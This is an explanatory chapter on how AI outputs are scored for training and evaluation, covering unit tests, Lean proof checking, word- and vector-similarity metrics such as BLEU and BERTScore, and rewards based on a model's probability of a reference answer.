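Infinitely many programs can solve the same programming task, so comparing a program's text with a reference program can't reliably show whether it is correct. A unit test instead runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The developer has to know the right output for a few inputs, but doesn't need a list of correct programs.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and there are two tests: the list 3, 8, 5 should give 8, and the list 2, 2, 9 should give 9. One program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. It passes both tests, but for the list −4, −1 it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

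A pass guarantees correct output on the tested inputs, under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show whether the program works on other inputs, or whether it is fast, secure or readable, unless the tests cover these too. If a program fails on a share q of possible inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and it takes 299 tests to reduce that chance below 5%. Rarer failures can be much harder to find. Good testers therefore include cases where programs tend to go wrong, such as negative numbers and empty lists, rather than choosing inputs at random.

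### Proof checkers

Tests can only sample a program's behaviour, whereas a proof checker examines every step of an argument. The best-known one is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. As Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, explains, Lean verifies a proof in full detail, down to the basic axioms of mathematics. The process has three parts:

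1. The author states the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. The author writes a proof in which every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or theorems that Lean has already accepted.
3. A small core program checks each step, and rejects the proof if any of them is invalid.

The checker doesn't need a reference proof and accepts any valid argument, including a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the decision. For example, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages after corrections, and a formal version passed a computer check only in November 2026. Formalisation also finds errors that human reviewers missed. The company Axiom Math reported 96 such errors, all minor,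 in 47 published papers on the classification of finite simple groups.

### A vast answer space with an exact checker

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines. If we assume ten tokens per line and a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible texts of that length has about 600 million digits, compared with 94 digits for texts of twenty tokens. Yet no human had to judge the proof's individual steps to score it.

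The agents had a known proof to follow, a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. But the same kind of checking works for new mathematics. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents this result and its consequence for the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before, and the new result settles it in all dimensions.

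These cases show that a vast answer space doesn't prevent scoring when an exact checker exists. But the model still has to find the proof, which means giving valid steps enough probability to produce them. If only complete proofs were rewarded, the reward would be zero for nearly every attempt at a hard theorem. Lean reduces this difficulty because an author can divide a proof into smaller theorems that the checker can accept or reject separately.

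### Whether the theorem says what its author meant

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not express the intended theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers include zero. If someone asks a model for natural numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to exclude zero, the model can answer 0, 1 and 1, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$, and Lean will accept the proof. An author can also add axioms or mark a step as unfinished, so a careful check includes a list of everything the proof relies on.

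Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof. This is much less work than checking the proof, but it isn't trivial. Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta paper from May 2026, which claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks, was full of errors. Experts who examined Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem concluded that it was sound.

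A pass also covers only the statement the author has formalised. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which is a broader statement than the one Lean checked.

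The same limit applies to collections of results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. Each took a model, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About a third came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

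### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Exact checkers are available for only some of the work people want from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They discuss forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most evaluations behind these forecasts use verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly, so they may provide little evidence about research as a whole. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

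This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Measuring growth would require repeating the experiment with successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The experiment also doesn't show what causes the gap. Exact rewards are one plausible explanation, since developers can train a model on millions of checked answers without paying anyone to read them. But the gap could also arise because open-ended research takes longer, gives less feedback along the way and requires the researcher to decide which questions are worth asking.

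A task that needs human judgement can later become exactly checkable. A few years ago, judging a long new proof meant finding experts willing to read it, but now a model can often translate the proof into Lean, which checks it automatically. Lean still can't check whether a theorem is important or its proof illuminating, so OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

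Outside mathematics and programming, restricting the questions also changes which subjects a test covers. When Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro for questions that work without answer options, the number of questions on law, psychology and history fell sharply.

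## Scoring an answer by its similarity to a reference

When no exact checker exists, a program can measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer. Some measures count shared words, and others compare vectors that represent meaning. Both kinds take little compute and always give the same response the same score.

### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is exact match, which gives a response 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programs usually convert both texts to lowercase and remove punctuation first. Exact match works well for answers like "408" or "Paris", but for the bridge question it rejects every response worded differently from the reference.

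Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (The tokens here are whole words.) Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The program converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".
2. It counts the words that the texts have in common. A word that occurs twice in both texts counts twice.
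3. It divides this count by the number of words in the response to get the precision P, and by the number of words in the reference to get the recall R.
4. It combines the two in a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The reference answer about the cracked girder has seven words without its article. The negated reference contains all seven plus "not", so P is 7/8, R is 1 and its token F1 is 0.93. The first paraphrase, "An inspection turned up a crack in the main girder", also has seven words after normalisation, but only "main" and "girder" are in the reference, so its token F1 is 2/7, or 0.29.

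BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, also takes word order into account. For n from 1 to 4, it calculates $p_n$, the share of the response's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" earns nothing extra. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

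$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \leq r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the number of words in the response and r the number in the reference. The penalty is necessary because very short responses can have perfect precision. For example, every word in "the main girder" is in the reference, but the response has three words and the reference has eight, so the penalty is $e^{1 - 8/3}$, or 0.19.

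If any of the four shares is zero, the geometric mean is also zero. A response that has no four-word sequence in common with the reference therefore scores 0, unless the program smooths the counts by adding a small amount to them.

ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. It divides the length of this series by the length of each text and combines the two results as token F1 does. The table gives all three scores for the bridge question. BLEU is unsmoothed, and both BLEU and ROUGE-L count articles.

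| Response | Correct? | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First paraphrase | Yes | 0.29 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other true cause | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fluent wrong answer | No | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Negated reference | No | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

All three measures rank the negated reference above every correct response except the reference itself. No pass mark can fix this, because any mark low enough to accept the first paraphrase also accepts the negation. The flood answer scores 0.11 on ROUGE-L only because it shares the word "the" with the reference.

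In tests of factual knowledge, the more common mistake was to reject correct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people re-mark answers that programs had scored by matching words. The people gave every model a higher score. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gained nearly 60 percentage points from the re-marking when its prompt contained no example answers. More than half of the matching failures involved answers that meant the same as a reference. The error also distorted comparisons between models, because a model that answers in full sentences rarely matches a two-word reference. When InstructGPT had a few examples in its prompt, the re-marking raised its score from unremarkable to the best on the test.

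### Comparing vectors

Cosine similarity, which Ong and colleagues used as a reward, compares vectors from a sentence encoder, each typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder to give paraphrases similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. For two texts with vectors a and b, the similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Scoring by cosine similarity can give credit to the answer "Its biggest steel beam had begun to split" even though that answer shares no words with the reference.

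BERTScore uses a separate vector for each token, which a language model computes from the token and its context. If the reference has token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the response has $y_1, \dots, y_m$, all scaled to length 1, then

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \; x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; x_i \cdot y_j$$

Precision is the average similarity between each token in the response and its best match in the reference, and recall is the average similarity between each token in the reference and its best match in the response. BERTScore F1 combines the two as before. Each word of the original reference still has an identical counterpart in the negated version, so recall is probably close to 1.

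Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences score highly. Users therefore often rescale a score s to (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b is 0.82, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.22.

Instead of relying on a general-purpose measure, developers can also train a scorer on ratings. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built one called PrefBERT from ModernBERT, a language model that represents text but doesn't write it. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and learned from about 19,000 examples, each consisting of a reference answer, a generated answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. It works as follows:

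1. It reads the reference and the generated answer as one text and converts them into a single vector **h**.
2. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in **h** and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, giving the score $\hat r = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.
3. During its training, it adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between $\hat r$ and the rating s, rescaled to (s − 1)/4.

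A scorer of this kind processes the answer and the reference together, so it could learn that a single "not" matters if its training examples include such cases. But PrefBERT's input doesn't include the question, so it can't detect when an answer unlike the reference is also correct.

### Adding references

Using several references can give credit to correct answers that a single reference misses. If the bridge question has the flood sentence as a second reference, and the score is the higher of the two token F1 values, the flood answer's score rises from 0 to 1. But the negated reference still scores 0.93, because adding a reference never lowers the maximum.

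BLEU combines references differently. For each sequence of words, it uses the highest count in any reference, and it takes r from the reference closest in length to the response. A response can therefore get credit for mixing parts of different references. With both the crack and the flood as references, the false statement "A flood had washed out the main girder" scores 0.84. It would score 0.53 against the flood alone and 0 against the crack alone.

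Extra references also help more with differences in content than with differences in wording. Two references cover both causes of the bridge's closure, but Dreyer and Marcu's experiment with translations showed that no practical number covers every wording.

### BLEU and human choices

BLEU does much better on long answers to open-ended requests than these examples suggest. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They excluded ties, had other language models write reference answers, and counted how often users had preferred the response with the higher BLEU. They compared BLEU with a rule that always picks the longer response and with two preference models, which are trained to predict people's choices without a reference.

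| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Preference model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Preference model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest preference model, but its results give 77.6%. A coin toss would agree with users half the time, so Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.30 for picking the longer response, 0.48 for BLEU with five references and 0.55 for the larger preference model. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between BLEU and the preference models could be close to zero or twice as large as measured.

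BLEU can succeed here because a response of several hundred words gives it many word sequences to compare. Some of these contain facts and others reflect the format. One user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The response that BLEU scored higher had the same two language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1. A wrong "not" has little effect on a score averaged over hundreds of words, but a response that is wrong or badly organised throughout usually shares less with a good reference.

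The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude or GPT-4o gave most of the benefit of five. However, each additional reference came from a different model, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of quality from the effect of number.

References of the wrong length also reduced agreement. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and across the reference models the difference in length had a correlation of −0.78 with agreement. Chang and colleagues suspect that a long reference adds many unmatched sequences, which obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty may also contribute. Against a reference of 450 words, it multiplies the scores of 100-word and 110-word responses by 0.030 and 0.045, so the longer one starts with a 50% advantage. Even so, agreement was lower without the penalty, and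 the penalty alone was not enough.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did when they had a single reference from Claude. The average of BLEU and a preference model's score, with both put on the same scale, agreed with users more often than either score alone, which suggests that the two scores measure partly different qualities.

In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the preference models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equal expressions can look entirely different, like "1/2" and "0.5". The program that split the text into words may also have mishandled equations and languages that don't put spaces between words.

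### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward in GRPO. They started with 50,000 English prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a collection that includes one reference answer for each. People wrote about 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. They had each untrained model answer the prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained three models on these prompts, with eight answers per group. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller preference model as the reward, with random rewards, and by supervised training on the reference answers.

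The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, graded by GPT-4.1 mini. GRPO took more steps to go through the data, so the table includes supervised training both for one pass and for the same 1,250 steps as GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
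| GRPO, preference model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own full training | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

(The Llama model had already had a round of supervised training on all 50,000 prompts, because it could barely follow instructions without it.)

BLEU works as a reward in this setting. It improved all three models, and random rewards gave poor results, so the gains didn't come from running GRPO alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, the preference model's small lead came from one test of 80 questions, and the two rewards were within a point of each other on the other three tests.

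With the same number of steps, supervised training to imitate the references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Supervised training needs the same references as BLEU but no sampling. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair, but these scores alone give little reason to prefer BLEU to supervised training.

The BLEU-trained model did better on other measurements. An automatic fact-checker compared claims in the 7B models' answers with web search results. The BLEU-trained model beat both alternatives on two sets of questions and roughly matched the one trained with the preference model on a third. This method checks the claims in an answer, but not whether they answer the question. The BLEU-trained model's answers were also less repetitive and shorter than those of the model with one pass of supervised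 training, averaging 686 tokens against 947. On creative tasks, it scored 66.7, close to the 67.2 for the model trained with the preference model, so rewarding similarity to one text did not visibly damage its creative writing.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the preference model, without knowing which model had written which answer. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second co-author strictly preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases. When both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The results are consistent with the two models' answers being similar in quality, but are too imprecise to establish it.

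The choice of training prompts had a large effect. In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 after training on random prompts, and 33.4 after training on those with the highest initial BLEU, which is slightly worse than no training. This may be because a model whose answers already resemble the references can raise its BLEU only by copying incidental wording. The preference model's results were nearly the same whether BLEU or the preference model itself had selected the prompts.

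Using more references improved agreement with people but did not improve training results. With the 1,000 hardest prompts, the original reference alone gave 45.3, while the original plus four from language models gave 44.2. Single references from o4-mini or Claude gave 42.9 and 42.4. Gemini's gave 34.6, almost no improvement on the untrained model. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut off the model's answers at 512. Across the five models that supplied single references, agreement with users correlated with training results at 0.34, which is very weak evidence with only five points.

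The practical argument for BLEU is that it is fast and inexpensive. The fastest program took 0.0008 seconds to score a response, about a fiftieth of the time the smaller preference model needed. Collecting extra references from four language models for all 50,000 prompts cost about $350. But nearly all the training prompts were of the kind on which BLEU does best, so the results are little evidence of how well it works for mathematics or other languages.

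### Relevance, quality and length

A score can separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones without showing which relevant answer is best. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities using 15,000 questions posted to Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025, such as "What is the least stressful job?". They had five models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each question in under 50 words, then removed every question that any model had declined to answer, which left 11,528. The references were people's direct replies, with a median of 14 per question.

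To find out what score an irrelevant answer would get, they compared the replies to each question with a model's answer to a different question. These mismatched answers have the same style and range of lengths as the real ones, so only the content is wrong.

They expressed differences as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its typical spread. When each question gives a pair of scores, the paired form is

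$$d = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference between the two scores and $s_\Delta$ the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.1 means that the first score is higher on 54% of questions, and a d of 2 means 98%. The statistic is useful here because with over 11,000 questions even trivial differences are statistically significant.

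| Measure | Real answers, by model | Mismatched answers | d, real against mismatched | Largest d between models | The same, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.286 to 0.292 | 0.047 | about 2 | below 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | 0.848 to 0.867 | 0.835 | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity distinguished real answers from mismatched ones very well, but gave all five models nearly the same average. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models, but it ranked them almost exactly from shortest answers to longest. Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers averaged 12 words, came first, while Llama-3.1-8B and Granite 3.1, which averaged 32 to 33 words, came last. A short answer can closely match a short reference reply, whereas a longer answer has more tokens without a good match, which lower its score.

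To correct for length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line to the scores and word counts of all the answers together, then subtracted the score the line predicts for each answer's length. The largest difference between models in BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The correction may be too strong, because it would also remove part of any real advantage that short answers had. One measure, MoverScore, kept its ranking of the models, and its largest difference between them fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. MoverScore calculates how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to become those of the other.

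Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that the training of sentence encoders explains the results for cosine similarity. If training pulls all texts on one topic close together, five relevant answers to the same question will have nearly identical scores. They didn't test this with an encoder trained differently. Another possible explanation is that the five models are similar in quality. When three larger language models rated how well the answers reflected the replies, the ratings also barely differed between the five models, with a largest d of 0.10 to 0.16. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing models known to differ in quality.

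The test with mismatched answers is also easy to pass. A false answer about a struck railing would presumably pass because it is relevant to the bridge's closure. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that a score can pass this test without tracking quality, and they had no human ratings with which to measure quality.

Their data also show that using many references raises the scores of irrelevant answers. For Mistral-7B's answers, the average share of words in common with a reply (BLEU restricted to single words) was 0.074, compared with 0.056 for mismatched answers, which were written for a different question. When only the best-matching reply counted, these figures rose to 0.22 and 0.17. The gap widened, but mismatched answers now scored more than twice as high as real answers had before. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a mismatched answer's score for comparison.

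### Similarity scores as rewards

Rescaling makes BERTScore easier for people to read but has no effect on GRPO, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. The scores need to put the answers in a group in the right order.

Li and colleagues compared four rewards in GRPO: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. They trained two Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions, using prompts that call for long answers. GPT-4 then rated answers to new prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated the answers to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table shows how many answers were rated 4 or higher.

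| Reward | 1.5B model, GPT-4's ratings | 3B model, GPT-4's ratings | 3B model, people's ratings | 3B model, average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39% | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 9% | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 7% | 48% | 41% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 65% | 71% | 51% | 258 |
| Preference model | 66% | 72% | 32% | 710 |
| Supervised training on references | 15% | 14% | 13% | 146 |

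ROUGE-L and BERTScore made both models worse according to GPT-4's ratings, and the smaller one much worse. People's ratings showed little effect on the 3B model. PrefBERT did better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore in both sets of ratings. GPT-4 rated the preference model's results as highly as PrefBERT's, but people disliked their length.

PrefBERT's advantage in human evaluations is less certain than it appears from the table. Its average human rating was 3.36, against 3.31 for ROUGE-L, and when people ranked the answers, its estimated win rate was 17.4%, against 17.1% for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT's overall figures are also lower than its published figures for each of the three prompt sets, which is impossible if both cover the same answers.

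BERTScore did poorly in Li and colleagues' study, but Chang and colleagues found it almost as good a reward as BLEU, with an average of 44.2 compared with 45.3. Chang and colleagues started from a model without instruction training, selected hard prompts and used five references for each prompt, four of them from strong language models. Li and colleagues instead started from models that already answered well, and some of their references were casual Reddit posts. Supervised training on their references reduced the share of good answers from 53% to 14%, which suggests that the references were worse than what the 3B model could already write. Rewarding similarity to such references can favour worse answers. PrefBERT used the same references but had learned from ratings of quality, which may have protected it from this problem.

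*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested BERTScore on a task where the reference is the right target by definition. A model was trained to reconstruct a text from the numbers that another language model computes internally while reading it. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and training made the one with the highest reward more probable relative to the one with the lowest. One reward was BERTScore F1 against the original text. For two others, a language model used only the reconstruction to answer a question, about the gist of the text for one reward and about a detail for the other, and a grader compared its answer with the original.

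| Reward | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore, and the small drops in the other two columns are within the variation that Zhao and colleagues found between repeated runs, so this isn't overoptimisation, in which the measured score rises while quality falls. Training on the questions improved the answers to both kinds of question but lowered BERTScore substantially, so the reconstructions that preserved more information scored lower on similarity. The comparison somewhat favours the question rewards, because the same language model supplied those rewards and the final scores. The experiment used pairs of answers instead of GRPO, so it doesn't settle the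 disagreement between the two earlier studies.

Counting words can also work better than comparing vectors. Wang and colleagues developed a way of scoring responses that needs no reference answer. A small language model reads a response and guesses which instruction it was written for, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. They tried several similarity measures on a benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Averaged over four small models, the results were:

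| Similarity measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Language model with 32 billion parameters, asked to rate similarity | 31.8% |
| Embeddings from RoBERTa | 27.7% |

Token F1 did only slightly better than BERTScore overall, and slightly worse with one of the four models. The embeddings from RoBERTa were barely better than guessing, but RoBERTa is a general language model, and an encoder trained to compare sentences might have done better. The texts compared were instructions, which are short and depend on exact names and numbers, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for long answers.

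Wang and colleagues explain the result with the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings because both are large American cities, even though confusing them changes an instruction completely. Token F1 falls when the words differ, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. If the real instruction is "Recommend restaurants in New York City", the wrong guess "Recommend restaurants in Los Angeles" scores 0.55 and the correct guess "Recommend restaurants in NYC" scores 0.60.

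## Using the model's probability of the reference as the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so developers can use the probability of a reference answer as the reward, and nobody has to grade free text. The method suits models that reason in writing before they answer. The model writes its reasoning z, then a program appends the reference answer a* and computes the probability that the model assigns to it. The reasoning receives a higher reward when it makes the reference answer more probable.

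In the bridge question, one piece of reasoning might cover the inspectors' report and another might focus on the damaged railing. The sentence "Inspectors found that the main girder was cracked" is more probable after the first. The score doesn't depend on the model's own answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. Scoring is also fast, because the program already has every token of the reference and can process them all in one pass. In *NOVER* (2025), scoring took about 5% of the training time.

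### Long references and normalisation

Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the probabilities of the reference's tokens, each computed from the question, the reasoning and the reference tokens before it. The table compares five ways of combining them, using a three-token reference as the example. The tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to show how much one token can matter.

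| Reward | Formula | First reasoning | Second reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, P(a* given Q, z) | $\prod q_t$ | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Log-probability | $\sum \ln q_t$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \ln q_t$ | −1.69 | −1.15 |
| Negative perplexity | $-\exp(-\frac{1}{n}\sum \ln q_t)$ | −5.41 | −3.17 |
| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum q_t$ | 0.537 | 0.550 |

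The probability of a reference is the product of its token probabilities, so it is tiny for a long reference. At 0.8 per token, it is 0.51 for three tokens and $2 \times 10^{-10}$ for 100. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.85, the reward rises by 0.10 for the short reference and by less than one ten-millionth for the long one, so the long reference has almost no influence on training. Using the log-probability as the reward reverses the imbalance, because the same improvement then adds 0.18 for the short reference and 6.1 for the long one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes the gain 0.06 for both.

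Dividing by the reference's length doesn't change how samples of reasoning for the same question compare. They all share one reference, so the division rescales their rewards equally, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the effect. If a method subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the reference's length affects how much each question counts.

Averaging the probabilities themselves can change the order within a group. Yu and colleagues prefer the average because a single unexpected synonym hardly affects it, but a single decisive word hardly affects it either. Suppose that after reasoning that the girder was sound, the model gives the first seven words of the bridge reference a probability of 0.9 each and "cracked" 0.001, for an average of 0.79. If it gives all eight words 0.7 after hesitant but correct reasoning, the average is lower, at 0.70, although the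 whole sentence is 120 times as probable.

Another variant subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that the reward measures how much the reasoning adds. The subtracted score is also the same for the whole group, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. Yu and colleagues still found that this variant raised accuracy by two to three points on two tests. Their method also sets negative results to zero, which changes the rewards within a group and may explain the gain.

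### Why it can replace a 0/1 reward

Suppose only one string is correct. In ordinary training, the model would write its reasoning, sample an answer a, and earn 1 if a equals a* and 0 otherwise. For given reasoning, the expected reward is

$$\sum_{a} P(a \mid Q, z)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] = P(a^* \mid Q, z)$$

because all the other terms are zero. The probability of the reference is therefore exactly the average that the 0/1 reward would reach if the model sampled endless answers after the same reasoning.

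Using this average directly removes the noise from sampling. Suppose half of a model's reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.2 and the other half gives it 0.4. The 0/1 reward is then 1 in 30% of cases, so its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability reward is always 0.2 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.01. The remaining 0.20 comes from drawing the answer:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}_z\big(P(a^* \mid Q,z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(a^* \mid Q,z)\,(1 - P(a^* \mid Q,z))\big]$$

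*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prove the corresponding result for the policy gradient, that the estimate without a sampled answer never has higher variance than the estimate with one.

The gradient also has an extra term, because this reward depends on the model's parameters:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[P(a^* \mid Q,z)\,\big(\nabla \log P(z \mid Q) + \nabla \log P(a^* \mid Q,z)\big)\Big]$$

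The first part reinforces the reasoning. The second is supervised training on the reference, weighted by the probability the model gives it after reasoning. With the log-probability as the reward, that weight is always 1. Zhou and colleagues object that if the model's reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference is 6, the model then learns to write "6" after that reasoning. With the probability as the reward, such an example would have almost no weight.

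### Four methods from 2025

VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, uses the plain probability of the reference as the reward. They kept only questions whose reference has fewer than seven tokens. They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a language model used as a matcher.

RLPR, by Yu and colleagues, uses the average probability of the reference answer's tokens as the reward and has no length limit. It also drops questions whose rewards vary little within the group. Its training set contained 77,000 questions outside mathematics.

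NOVER ranks the reasoning in each group by the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted for the length of the reasoning. For factual tasks only the top-ranked reasoning receives a reward, while for open-ended tasks lower-ranked reasoning receives a smaller reward. Its seven datasets include story writing, translation and questions about emotions.

| Method | Model | Test | Before | Alternative training | With the method |
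|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% (matcher) | 67.2% |
| RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven tests | 40.9% | 52.0% (matcher), 52.6% (rule-based checker) | 53.6% |
| NOVER | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven datasets | 31.1% | 38.9% (supervised) | 47.3% |

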